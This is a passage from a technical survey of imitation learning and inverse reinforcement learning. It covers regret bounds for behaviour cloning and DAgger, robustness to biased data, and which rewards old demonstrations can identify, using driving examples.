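This bound is linear in $H$ if $u$ does not grow with $H$, which holds when the expert can recover within a few steps. If the expert loses 5 steps of reward getting back from the shoulder, a clone that disagrees on 0.1% of its own steps has a regret of at most $5 \times 100 \times 0.001 = 0.5$. If there is a ditch beside the lane, $u$ can be 100 and the bound goes back to 10. More labelling does not reduce $u$, because $u$ depends on the road.

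The guarantee for DAgger combines this with a result from online learning. Each new clone is the best fit to all the data so far, and for strongly convex, bounded losses such a sequence does nearly as well on average as the best single policy in hindsight. With unlimited trajectories per round, Ross and colleagues show that after a number of rounds of order $uH$, ignoring logarithmic factors, some clone in the sequence has a regret of at most $uH\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the loss of the best single policy in the learner's class, averaged over the states from all $N$ rounds. With only a few trajectories per round, their bound requires a number of rounds of order $u^2H^2$. For $u=5$ and $H=100$, the two figures are 500 and 250,000 rounds, before constants. Both are worst-case figures, and Ross and colleagues think that a finer analysis could lower the second. They report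 that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game, with a human expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planner as the expert.

If no policy in the class can imitate the expert across all the states the clones have visited, the term $\epsilon_N$ stays large no matter how many rounds are run.

### If the learner can represent the expert

The bound $H^2\epsilon$ depends on the error rate $\epsilon$ but does not determine how quickly $\epsilon$ falls with more demonstrations. If the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, the answer is much more favourable to cloning.

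Take a deterministic expert whose policy belongs to a finite class $\Pi$, and choose any policy in the class that reproduces every recorded action in $n$ complete trajectories. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a policy departs from the expert somewhere along a fresh expert trajectory. Such a policy agrees with all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-\rho)^n \le e^{-\rho n}$. Since there are at most $|\Pi|$ candidates, with probability $1-\delta$ every policy that fits all the data has $\rho \le \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. On a trajectory without a departure the clone earns exactly what the expert earns. If no episode can return more than $R$, then

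$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le R\,\rho \le \frac{R\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, $\rho$ is at most 0.017. If the total reward for a drive is at most 100, the clone loses at most 1.7. If the only reward is 1 for arriving, the clone loses at most 0.017, however long the drive is.

This is consistent with the bound of Ross and Bagnell. If the error per step is $\epsilon$, the probability $\rho$ of a departure somewhere on the trajectory is at most $H\epsilon$. Since $R$ is at most $H$, $R\rho \le H^2\epsilon$. The newer argument bounds $\rho$ directly, without using the error per step.

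Foster and colleagues (2024) analysed cloning with the log loss, which maximises the probability of the complete recorded trajectories. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) credits them with showing that the apparent gap between cloning and interactive imitation disappears when the learner can accurately represent the expert's policy. Nearly horizon-free bounds are then possible.

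The bound can depend on the horizon $H$ again through the size of the policy class. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a separate rule for each step, there are $A^{SH}$ deterministic policies, and the logarithm of that number is $SH\ln A$. The bound becomes $R\,SH\ln A/n$ plus a small term for $\delta$, so the bound is quadratic in $H$ again if $R = H$.

In such unstructured problems, the loss does grow quadratically with the horizon. Suppose a road has 100 sections, each with two rare hazards of its own. Each hazard occurs on one trip in 1,000, and the driver has to swerve to the correct side, which can't be inferred from any other hazard. A crash forfeits all later reward. After 1,000 demonstrations, about 37% of the hazards have never appeared. The clone has to guess when it meets one of these, and it loses about 1.9 units of reward per trip on average. On a road twice as long, with new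 hazards in each added section, it loses about four times as much. Expert labels on 1,000 of the clone's own trips would hardly help, because the hazards are just as rare on those trips. Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) proved lower bounds for tabular problems of this kind, in work that Viano and colleagues describe as focusing on the optimal dependence on the horizon. If one rule covered every hazard ("swerve away from the obstacle"), a few examples would be enough and the length of the road would hardly matter.

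### If it cannot

Often the policy class does not contain the expert's policy. The network may be too small, or the expert may have used a mirror outside the camera's view. Some error $\epsilon$ then remains however many demonstrations there are, and the regret depends on where the clone makes its errors. Suppose the clone's share of time in any state is at most $C$ times the expert's. The transfer inequality then limits its error rate in its own states to $C\epsilon$, and the bound of Ross and colleagues gives a regret of at most $uCH\epsilon$.

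*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer et al., 2021) distinguishes three regimes of covariate shift, and a similar division follows from the bounds here. If the learner can represent the expert, enough complete demonstrations remove the problem. If it can't, but $C$ is moderate, the old demonstrations contain the states that matter and the growth is still linear, though it helps to choose carefully which errors to tolerate. If it can't and $C$ is huge or infinite, the demonstrations contain no evidence about the states where the clone ends up, and someone has to supply more, for instance by labelling those states.

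| What is known | Bound on regret | Needs expert labels in the clone's states? |
|---|---|---|
| Error $\epsilon$ in the expert's states | $H^2\epsilon$ | No |
| The class contains a deterministic expert; $n$ complete trajectories | $R\ln(\lvert\Pi\rvert/\delta)/n$ | No |
| Error $\epsilon$ in the expert's states; state ratio at most $C$; recovery costs at most $u$ | $uCH\epsilon$ | No |
| Error $\epsilon_\pi$ in the clone's own states; recovery costs at most $u$ | $uH\epsilon_\pi$ | Yes, to make $\epsilon_\pi$ small |

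The claims that "cloning fails quadratically" and "cloning needs no interaction" thus seem to conflict mostly because the two results hold different things fixed. Ross and Bagnell fix an error rate and derive the worst outcome it allows, while Foster and colleagues fix a policy class that contains the expert and ask how much data cloning needs.

### Continuous actions

All of these bounds count how often the clone disagrees with the expert, which is reasonable when the choice is whether to brake. With continuous actions such as steering angles, the clone never matches the expert exactly, so it disagrees at every step and the bounds are useless. A useful bound for continuous actions has to account for how large the errors are and whether they grow.

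Let $x_h$ be the car's distance in metres from the centre of the lane at step $h$, and let $a_h$ be the steering action, with $x_{h+1} = 0.9\,x_h + a_h$. Without steering, the car drifts back towards the centre. An expert who starts there does not steer, so every demonstration has $x=0$ and $a=0$. Suppose one clone learns $a = 0.001$ everywhere and another learns $a = 0.001 + 0.3x$. On the demonstrations, both clones' actions differ from the expert's by one millimetre. When they drive from the centre themselves, the first settles one centimetre away from it. The second follows $x_{h+1} = 1.2\,x_h + 0.001$, so it is 19 centimetres from the centre after 20 steps and 45 metres after 50.

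Errors here grow exponentially with the horizon, even though the environment damps deviations and the expert does nothing difficult. The instability comes from the clone's response to its own errors, and data recorded only at $x=0$ can't rule it out. Demonstrations that range half a metre to either side would rule it out, because at $x=0.5$ the second clone is off by 15 centimetres, which shows up immediately in the fit. For continuous control, some spread in the old demonstrations may help more than a larger number of perfect ones.

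### What interaction adds when the policy is hard to represent

Viano and colleagues study a learner that can represent the expert's value function but not the expert's policy. The value function gives the expected return from taking an action in a state and following the expert's policy afterwards. It can be much simpler than the policy. For example, an expert may choose between two equally good lanes by habit. A clone has to reproduce that habit, while the value function only has to assign both lanes the same value.

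Their main negative result is about offline imitation. They construct families of problems with a horizon of only 2. For each family, a class of two value functions contains the correct one for every problem. Any offline algorithm still needs on the order of $X/\eta$ expert trajectories to bring the expected regret below $\eta$, where the number of states grows in proportion to $X$. The horizon is too short for compounding errors to explain this requirement.

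A second construction has two possible problems with three states each, and a learner that chooses actions only by their learned values. Two actions have equal value under the expert, who always takes one of them. The learner can't tell them apart, so it picks between them at random and often reaches states that never appear in the demonstrations. Its expected regret is at least $1/4$ in one of the two problems, no matter how many trajectories it has.

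The difficulty goes away when the learner has expert labels along its own trajectories. Viano and colleagues propose an interactive algorithm, OVI, for which the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions and not with the number of states. But that number also grows steeply with $H$ and $1/\eta$, as $H^5$ and $1/\eta^4$.

The offline lower bound also stops applying if the expert's trajectories cover enough. Specifically, every policy the algorithm might output must, at every step, visit each state with probability at most $C_\infty$ times the expert's. If the expert is also optimal and the class contains the expert's value function, an existing offline method called SPOIL succeeds with an amount of data that grows with $C_\infty^4$, or with $C_\infty^2$ if the class is convex. Raising $C_\infty$ from 1 to 10 therefore multiplies the bound on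 the data by 10,000, or by 100 in the convex case. Viano and colleagues do not consider the condition easy to satisfy in practice. It is demanding because it applies to every policy the algorithm might output, not only the good ones.

Even knowing the true reward does not always fix this. In another family of two-step problems, a learner that knows the reward exactly and can query the expert as it goes still needs on the order of $X/\eta$ rounds. The reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them, so the learner must also discover the dynamics.

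Viano and colleagues ran small experiments on four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had layers of 2 to 64 units. The offline methods had 10 expert trajectories and the interactive ones had 10 rounds of labels, with 50 random seeds. When the learner's network was as large as the expert's, cloning and DAgger both performed well in all four tasks. Both got worse as the network shrank, while OVI held up best. These results fit the theory, since ten old trajectories were enough for a learner with the expert's capacity, and DAgger's labels did not make up for a network that was too small. However, Viano and colleagues used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all steps, so they did not test the algorithm that their theorem covers.

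### Demonstrations from oddly sampled states

So far the demonstrations have been the expert's complete trajectories, but stored data are often incomplete. A sensor may have failed every summer, or someone may have kept only short clips. The actions are still the expert's, but the states no longer follow the expert's occupancy distribution, so even the bound $H^2\epsilon$ can't be reliably computed from the data.

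Seo and colleagues show this with the three-state example. The expert spends 1% of its 100 steps in the first state. If only 0.1% of the stored data come from that state, and the rest come from the state the expert stays in, the measured error falls to $0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$. Multiplying by $H^2$ gives 1, but the true regret is still 10.

Their method, DrilDICE, trains the clone against the worst plausible mix of states. With $\mu$ for the stored data, $p_0$ for the starting distribution and $\ell$ for the cloning loss, the objective is

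$$\min_{\pi}\max_{d}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[\ell(\pi(s),\pi_E(s))\big] - \alpha\,D_f(d\,\|\,\mu),$$

where $d$ has to satisfy, in every state,

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

The penalty $D_f$ measures how much $d$ differs from the data, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The constraint restricts $d$ to occupancies that some policy could produce, since a policy can only be in a state by starting there or by arriving from a previous state. Without the constraint and the penalty, the maximisation would put all its weight on the worst state. In practice, the algorithm computes a weight $d/\mu$ for each stored transition and then fits the clone to the weighted data. The weight is higher where the clone's errors are large or lead to further errors.

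If the set of mixes contains the expert's true occupancy, the regret is at most $H^2$ times the worst loss over the set. This corrects for biased collection, but the bound still grows quadratically in $H$. No one can confirm from the biased data alone that the set is large enough to contain the true occupancy.

Seo and colleagues tested the method on a four-room grid and on three simulated legged robots. In the grid, they resampled expert data so that one room, or one direction of movement, made up 40% of it. For the robots, they changed the share of states or actions near a reference point, kept mostly early, middle or late steps, or cut trajectories into segments. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to the expert. DR-BC is an earlier robust method without the flow constraint.

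| Test data | Plain cloning | DR-BC | DrilDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, third room oversampled | 88.5 | 88.7 | 95.0 |
| The same, worst quarter of episodes | 55.3 | 55.9 | 80.2 |
| Walker, half the states near the reference point | 22.9 | 45.1 | 73.7 |
| Walker, mostly late steps | 8.1 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| Cheetah, mostly early steps | 72.7 | 61.8 | 77.1 |
| Cheetah, mostly late steps | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
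| Hopper, mostly middle steps | 27.7 | 23.2 | 25.6 |

DrilDICE had the highest mean score in 17 of the 18 settings with changed proportions and in 11 of the 12 with selected time steps. In the settings with segments, its score rose steadily as the number of segments grew. Each robot result comes from only five runs.

The cheetah rows show that reweighting can't do much for states that hardly occur. The first tenth of the episode supplies 41% of the draws in the early-step data but only about one in 100,000 in the late-step data, and both methods score close to zero. The tests may also have been easier than working with real archives, because Seo and colleagues added one example of every state to the grid data and at least one complete trajectory to the robot data. They did not test changes in the dynamics or mistakes by the expert.

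In the grid with the third room oversampled, a variant that weights towards the *best* plausible mix scored 94.2, almost as much as DrilDICE. Much of the gain there may therefore come from restricting the weights to real occupancies rather than from pessimism about the clone's errors. On the robots, the best-case variant usually did worse than plain cloning, although it improved considerably with a different $D_f$. Seo and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between the clone's error and its return, so a lower cloning loss alone is not a reason to expect better driving.

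### When copying is enough

If the expert is deterministic and actions are discrete, a clone can be tested without a reward by comparing its actions with the expert's on complete held-out expert trajectories. The fraction of trajectories on which they differ at any step estimates $\rho$, and the regret is at most $R\rho$ under *any* reward whose return per episode lies between 0 and $R$. If the clone matches the expert throughout 300 held-out drives, $\rho$ is below 1% with 95% confidence, so when the return per drive lies between 0 and 100, the regret is at most 1. There is then little reason to learn a reward for the same task.

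The test is strict, because a single harmless difference counts as a failure. If many drives fail it, the next step is to find out how much harm the disagreements do. If the expert could recover in a few steps and is still available, the natural choice is to have the expert label the clone's own drives, provided the clone can make its early mistakes somewhere harmless. If the expert couldn't recover, labels help less, and it is better to cover the dangerous states in the training data before the clone reaches them. If the data came from an odd mix of states, there may be no whole trajectories to hold out. Robust weights are then an easy improvement, but bounding the clone's regret still requires a trial in the environment or a few new complete demonstrations.

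Learning a reward is worth the effort in other circumstances. The policy may have to work on different roads, where the expert's aims still apply but the demonstrated actions no longer do. The expert may be gone while a simulator or the real environment is still available, so the learner can practise recoveries that nobody demonstrated. Or the expert's habits may be too intricate to copy while their purpose is simple. In each case the learner also needs information about the dynamics, from interaction, a learned model or data with wider coverage, because even the exact reward does not specify where each action leads.

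## What old demonstrations can establish about the reward

Many rewards explain the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind does not distinguish them. That requires an assumption or a different kind of data. Old data also tend to lack some states or actions, so even the set of rewards that fit is uncertain. Better coverage reduces this uncertainty, and the offline theorems give the rate. The discussion assumes throughout that the expert's reward has not changed.

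### Every reward that fits

Zhao and colleagues write the feasible rewards as a formula, which goes back to Ng and Russell. Choose any function $V_h(s)$, with $V_{H+1}=0$, and any function $A_h(s,a) \ge 0$. Then the expert is optimal under

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s') \mid s,a\big] - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s\}.$$

$V_h(s)$ is the return the expert expects from state $s$ at step $h$. The advantage term $A_h(s,a)$ is the return lost by taking a non-expert action once and then following the expert. Moving the expected next value to the left-hand side shows that an expert action has value $V_h(s)$ and any other action has value $V_h(s) - A_h(s,a)$. No action is therefore better than the expert's, so the reward is feasible. Conversely, every feasible reward between $-1$ and $1$ comes from some choice of $V$ and $A$.

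If the expert is exactly optimal, demonstrations determine only which actions the last term applies to, not $V$ or the size of $A$. For instance, with $V=0$ and $A=1$, the reward is 0 for the expert's actions and $-1$ for all others. A reward built this way is feasible for every expert, but it only encodes which actions the expert takes.

An expert who makes occasional mistakes reveals more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an expert who maximises discounted return plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the action choice. Such an expert takes better actions exponentially more often, so the action probabilities reveal how much worse each action is. The rewards that fit a policy $\pi$ are then exactly

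$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s') \mid s,a\big],$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, and one number per state remains free.

Suppose a driver can steer for the lane or the shoulder at each step and always reaches the one they choose. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the driver steer for the lane 98.2% of the time from either place (odds of $e^4$ to 1). This behaviour is consistent with a *steering reward* of 4 for steering towards the lane from either place. It is also consistent with a *lane reward* of 4.44 for every step that begins in the lane, whichever way the driver then steers. Steering for the lane earns the lane reward one step later, which is worth $0.9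 \times 4.44 = 4$ now.

### When the ambiguity matters

As long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same, the choice between these two rewards does not affect which policy is better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that all the rewards in the family of Cao and colleagues give the same difference in return between any two policies. The terms in $v$ cancel along a trajectory except for $v$ at the starting state, which is the same for both policies. In the example, if the car starts in the lane, always steering for the lane gives a return 40 higher than always steering for the shoulder under either reward. Even $\log \pi$ would work as the reward, so a good probabilistic clone is enough for this kind of comparison.

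If the discount factor drops to 0.5, the same comparison gives 8 under the steering reward and 4.4 under the lane reward. A change in the environment can also make the two rewards give different results.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) generalises this point. It characterises which changes to a reward are undetectable from each source of data, even with infinite data, and compares them with the changes that don't affect a later task. The ambiguity is harmless if none of the undetectable changes affects the task. Whether old demonstrations are sufficient therefore depends on what the reward will be used for.

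### Data that reduce the ambiguity

Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can identify the reward up to a constant. In the driving example, a driver with a discount factor of 0.5 would still steer for the lane 98.2% of the time under the steering reward, but only about 90% of the time under the lane reward. One more set of demonstrations, from this driver, would therefore distinguish the two rewards.

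The exact condition is that no two functions $w$ and $\tilde w$, both non-constant, satisfy

$$w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(s') \mid s,a\big] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\big[\tilde w(s') \mid s,a\big] \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

where the tilde marks the second discount factor and the second environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping, which means adding terms in $v$ like those above. If one shaping function in the first environment and another in the second turn the same reward into identical shaped rewards, the two data sets cannot identify it.

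An archive recorded under varying conditions can therefore be more informative than a uniform one of the same size, provided the expert's reward stayed the same. But the conditions have to differ enough. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, for example, the two rewards predict 98.20% and 98.12% in the second data set, and telling them apart would take roughly 100,000 observed choices. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the linear system behind their theorem has to be well conditioned, because estimates of the policy and the transitions always contain errors.

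A single data set can be enough to identify the reward if episodes have a known length, the reward is the same at every step and the final reward is known, because the expert's behaviour near the end provides extra information. If there is no final reward, a driver with the lane reward has no reason to care where the car goes after the last step of a trip and would steer either way equally often, while a driver with the steering reward would still choose the lane 98.2% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that such data identify the reward up to a constant if the available action sequences produce enough variety in the states visited. Using this result requires knowing how far each recorded step was from the end of its episode.

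Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the driving example, this excludes the steering reward and leaves only the lane reward, up to a constant. Data can contradict this assumption but can't confirm it. If the driver's odds of choosing the lane differed between the lane and the shoulder, no state-only reward would fit. If the odds were equal, both a state-only reward and the steering reward would fit.

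All of these results assume that we know $\lambda$, the discount factors, the transition probabilities and the expert's exact action probabilities in every state. They also depend on the entropy model of the expert's mistakes. If the expert is exactly optimal, we can identify much less about the reward.

### Reward Learning with Pessimism

Zhao and colleagues propose an algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), that takes a given $V$ and $A$ and estimates everything else in the feasible-reward formula from a fixed data set.

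In each of $K$ episodes the behaviour policy determines which states appear, and the expert only labels them, by naming an action or by endorsing or rejecting the recorded one. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting which states followed each state-action pair at each step.
2. Collect the actions that the expert endorsed in each state, as an estimate of the support of the expert's policy (the actions it takes with positive probability).
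3. Compute a penalty $b_h(s,a)$ that is large where the data are thin.
4. Put the estimates into the formula and subtract the penalty:

$$\hat r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[V_{h+1}(s') \mid s,a\big] - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{a \text{ not endorsed in } s\} - b_h(s,a).$$

Apart from a constant and a small term that depends on the desired accuracy, the penalty is

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{L\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(V_{h+1})}{n}} + \frac{HL}{n},\; H\right\},$$

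where $n$ is the number of visits to the pair at that step and $L$ collects logarithmic factors. The variance is that of $V_{h+1}$ over the next state. With high probability the penalty exceeds the combined error from the transitions and the expert's support, so $\hat r$ is nowhere higher than the reward that exact knowledge would have given.

Suppose we have 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, and at a given step 9,800 cars are in the lane and 200 are on the shoulder. Assume for simplicity that all the cars in each place took the same action. With $L = 20$, a standard deviation of 10 and a constant of 1, the penalty is about 0.7 in the lane and 13 on the shoulder. The difference steers a planner away from the shoulder, as intended, but even the lane's penalty is large for rewards between $-1$ and $1$.

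### What the theorem guarantees

To state the guarantee, choose an evaluation policy $\pi$. The error between two rewards is the gap between the returns that $\pi$ would still collect under each of them, averaged over the states that $\pi$ reaches and taken at the worst step. Zhao and colleagues show that this error is at most $\epsilon$ for every $(V,A)$ in a chosen set $\Theta$ if the number of episodes is of order

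$$\frac{H^4\,S\,C^\star \log\mathcal{N}}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{H^2\,S\,C^\star}{\Delta\,\epsilon}.$$

$C^\star$ is their average form of concentrability, for $\pi$ relative to the behaviour policy. $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different functions $V$ are in $\Theta$, up to a small tolerance, and $\log\mathcal{N}$ is at most of order $S$. The second term applies only if the expert names actions, and $\Delta$ is the smallest probability among the actions the expert takes. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If $\pi$ is the expert's policy and the rewards in the family are at most 1 in absolute value, $H^3$ replaces $H^4$ in the leading term.

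For some problems, every algorithm needs at least on the order of $H^2 S\,C^\star \min\{S,A\}/\epsilon^2$ episodes, where $A$ is now the number of actions. Because of this lower bound, the dependence on coverage and accuracy can't be improved, and neither can the dependence on $S$ if there are at least as many actions as states. A factor of $H^2$ between the upper and lower bounds remains unexplained. With two states, two actions, $H=100$, $C^\star=5$ and $\epsilon=1$, the upper bound is about $2 \times 10^9$ episodes and the lower bound about $2 \times 10^5$, before constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing data sets than for deciding whether a particular one is large enough.

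A reward estimate can have a small error along the expert's trajectories and still be inadequate for planning. Suppose the true reward is 1 per step in the lane and 0 on the shoulder, and the expert never leaves the lane. An estimate of 1 in the lane and 2 on the shoulder has no error along the expert's trajectories, but a planner that maximizes it drives on the shoulder and earns almost none of the true reward. An estimate far below the true reward everywhere can also be useless, because the gap can vary from place to place.

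The planning result therefore needs both conditions. Let $\pi$ be within $\bar\epsilon$ of optimal under $r$, let the error between $\hat r$ and $r$ for $\pi$ be at most $\epsilon$, and let $\hat r \le r$ everywhere. If a planner finds a policy $\hat\pi$ within $\epsilon'$ of optimal under $\hat r$, then

$$J(\hat\pi, r) \ge J(\hat\pi,\hat r) \ge J(\pi,\hat r) - \epsilon' \ge J(\pi,r) - \epsilon - \epsilon' \ge \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', r) - \epsilon - \epsilon' - \bar\epsilon.$$

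The first step uses $\hat r \le r$, and the third uses closeness. Zhao and colleagues state the result with $2\bar\epsilon$, which is slightly looser.

### Which reward the guarantee is about

The theorem shows that we can estimate the map from $(V,A)$ to rewards. For each choice of $V$ and $A$, the estimated reward is close to the one we would get if we knew the transitions and the expert's policy exactly. The planning result then bounds the regret under that reward. The expert's own reward corresponds to a particular $V$ and $A$, which the theorem does not identify.

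Choosing $V$ and $A$ only for imitation can still give a regret bound under the expert's reward. For a deterministic expert, we can set $V=0$ and $A=1$. A policy within $\eta$ of optimal under this reward then takes at most $\eta$ non-expert actions per episode on average. If a single such action lowers the expected return under the expert's own reward by at most $u$ when the expert takes over afterwards, the regret is at most $u\eta$, by the same argument as for DAgger. With $u = 5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.5. Unlike cloning, this approach lets the planner use the transition counts to avoid states where the expert's choice is unknown. But the bound doesn't carry over to a new task or environment, because the reward contains no information about the expert's aims beyond their actions.

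When the expert also drove in all the episodes, no separate labels are needed and $C^\star$ can be set to 1. The number of episodes is then of order $H^3 S \log\mathcal{N}/\epsilon^2$, under the same limit on the size of the rewards. But the estimate is then guaranteed to be close only under the expert's own occupancy. In places the expert never went, the penalty makes the estimate low, so it can't be used to tell which of those places are really dangerous.

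### What partial coverage permits

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, object to Zhao and colleagues' requirement that the expert be optimal in every state. They consider it unrealistic unless the data cover everything, and unnecessary if the reward will only be used to train a policy from the same starting states. They instead require optimality only from the starting distribution, so the expert's choices in states it never reaches no longer matter.

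Even this smaller requirement depends on transitions that may be missing from the data. For example, we can't know that the expert was right not to swerve without knowing where swerving leads. Lazzati and colleagues therefore consider every transition model that agrees with the data on the recorded state-action pairs. They define an inner set of rewards feasible under all these models and an outer set of rewards feasible under at least one. The true feasible set lies between the two, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter pair can be learned from the data.

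Suppose the expert always keeps to the lane and nobody in the data ever swerved.

| Candidate reward | Feasible? |
|---|---|
| 1 for keeping to the lane, 0 for everything else | Yes, wherever swerving leads |
| 1 for any step in the lane, 2 for any step on the shoulder | Only if swerving does not lead to the shoulder |
| 3 for swerving in the lane, at most 1 for everything else | No, because the expert should at least swerve on the last step |

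IRLO estimates the inner and outer sets by treating observed frequencies as exact, so with a finite sample it can wrongly include or exclude a reward. A more cautious version, PIRLO, allows for every transition model within a margin of error around those frequencies, which shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one. With high probability, a reward in PIRLO's inner set makes the expert exactly optimal, however little data there is, and a reward outside its outer set is infeasible. Checking a candidate reward takes time of order $H S^2 A \log S$, so PIRLO can check rewards produced by another IRL algorithm. A reward in the outer set but not the inner one remains undecided without more data.

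The expert's trajectories only have to contain every state-action pair that the expert visits at each step, so the number needed does not depend on the desired accuracy $\epsilon$. If the rarest pair occurs in one trajectory in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 trajectories for a 95% chance of seeing it. Estimating the transition probabilities takes a number of trajectories from the behaviour policy that grows with $1/\epsilon^2$. PIRLO's pessimism adds a term of order $H^6/(\rho\,\epsilon^2)$, where $\rho$ is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits a pair that the expert visits. Lazzati and colleagues prove no lower bound, so it isn't known whether this much data is necessary.

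Lazzati and colleagues prove that when only the expert's trajectories are available, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in the same state. The data don't show where the other actions lead, and one of them might lead somewhere at least as good, so the expert's choice is guaranteed to be correct only if its immediate reward is at least as high. A driver who brakes before a blind bend may dislike braking and do it to avoid a crash, but no reward in the inner set can express this, because it must give braking at least as high an immediate reward as not braking. This restriction brings IRL close to cloning.

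The restriction goes away once the data show a non-expert action leading somewhere different from the expert's action. The inner set then contains rewards under which the expert gives up something now for a later benefit. Old logs from a worse driver can therefore help in learning a reward, even without expert action labels, because they show the consequences of actions the expert avoided.

### Reward recovery by classification and regression

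The algorithms so far count visits to states, which is impossible with camera images. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proposes a method, GenPQR, that uses standard supervised learning. It assumes the entropy model of the expert and resolves the ambiguity through an explicit normalisation. The user picks a reference policy $\mu$ and fixes its average reward in each state at a chosen value $g(s)$:

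$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,r(s,a) = g(s).$$

Exactly one reward in the family of Cao and colleagues satisfies this. To find it with $\lambda = 1$, GenPQR

1. trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions, which gives an estimate $\hat u(s,a)$ of $\log\pi(a \mid s)$;
2. solves $Q(s,a) = \hat u(s,a) - g(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]$ by repeated regression, where $a'$ comes from $\mu$;
3. returns $\hat r(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'}\mu(a' \mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a') + g(s)$.

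In the driving example, the normalisation determines whether the method returns the steering reward or the lane reward. Assuming that steering for the shoulder earns 0 from either place gives the steering reward. Assuming that it earns 4.44 from the lane and 0 from the shoulder gives the lane reward. Both rewards fit the data perfectly, so the method makes the choice explicit but gives no reason for it.

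The error bound requires three coverage conditions. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of states in the data and $d_\mu$ the long-run distribution of states under the reference policy.

- The expert must take every action that $\mu$ takes, with a ratio $\mu/\pi$ of at most $C_1$.
- The data must cover the states that $\mu$ visits in the long run, with a ratio $d_\mu/\rho$ of at most $C_2$.
- The states that follow one step after the data must in turn be states that $\mu$ visits, with a ratio of at most $C_3$.

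With root-mean-square errors over the data, the bound is

$$\|\hat r - r\| \le \sqrt{C_1}\left\{\|\hat Q - Q\| + \left(1 + \frac{\gamma\sqrt{C_1C_2C_3}}{1-\gamma}\right)\|\hat u - \log\pi\|\right\},$$

where $r$ is the normalised reward and $Q$ is the exact solution of the equation in step 2 for the estimated $\hat u$. The factor on the classifier's error depends heavily on the choice of $\mu$. For the driver with $\gamma=0.9$ who steers for the lane 98.2% of the time, and data from the same driver's long-run behaviour, it comes out as follows.

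| Reference policy $\mu$ | $C_1$ | $C_2$ | $C_3$ | Factor on the classifier's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane or shoulder with equal probability | 27.8 | 27.8 | 2.0 | about 1,850 |
| Always steer for the lane | 1.02 | 1.02 | infinite | no bound |
| The expert's own policy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

With the evenly split policy, a classifier error of 0.01 thus allows a reward error of up to 18.5, although the rewards differ by only about 4. With the expert's own policy, the reward error is at most 0.1. Using the expert's policy requires knowing the average reward the expert earns in each state, which demonstrations do not contain. The paper suggests estimating it from a second data set that records states and outcomes, such as patients' results under standard care.

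The paper's finite-sample bound also weakens when the expert is nearly deterministic, because it contains a factor $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the smallest probability that the expert or the classifier gives to any action. An action the expert never takes has a log-probability of minus infinity, so the method can't assign it a reward. RLP and PIRLO can both handle a deterministic expert.

In simulations with 100 random seeds, the paper compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that fixes the reward of a single anchor action. Both methods used the same estimated policy. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor action, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common anchor action, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR.

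The paper also tested adding a second data set in a problem with 20 actions. Adding 5,000 trajectories of states and outcomes lowered the error to 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor action. Adding only 100 made no clear difference. The anchor action's true reward was zero in these simulations, so they measure estimation error under a correct normalisation. They do not test what happens when the user picks a wrong one.

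### One correct demonstration per state

Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *ROIL* that some common IRL methods fail even when the data have complete coverage and correct labels. These methods look for a policy whose occupancy matches the frequencies in the data, which is reasonable if the expert's own driving produced those frequencies.

The following numbers adapt their example. A car starts on a main road. At each step on the main road, the driver can stay or turn onto a side road and never return. Trying to stay fails 1% of the time, and the car ends up on the side road. The expert always tries to stay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert's occupancy is 91.7% on the main road and 8.3% on the side road.

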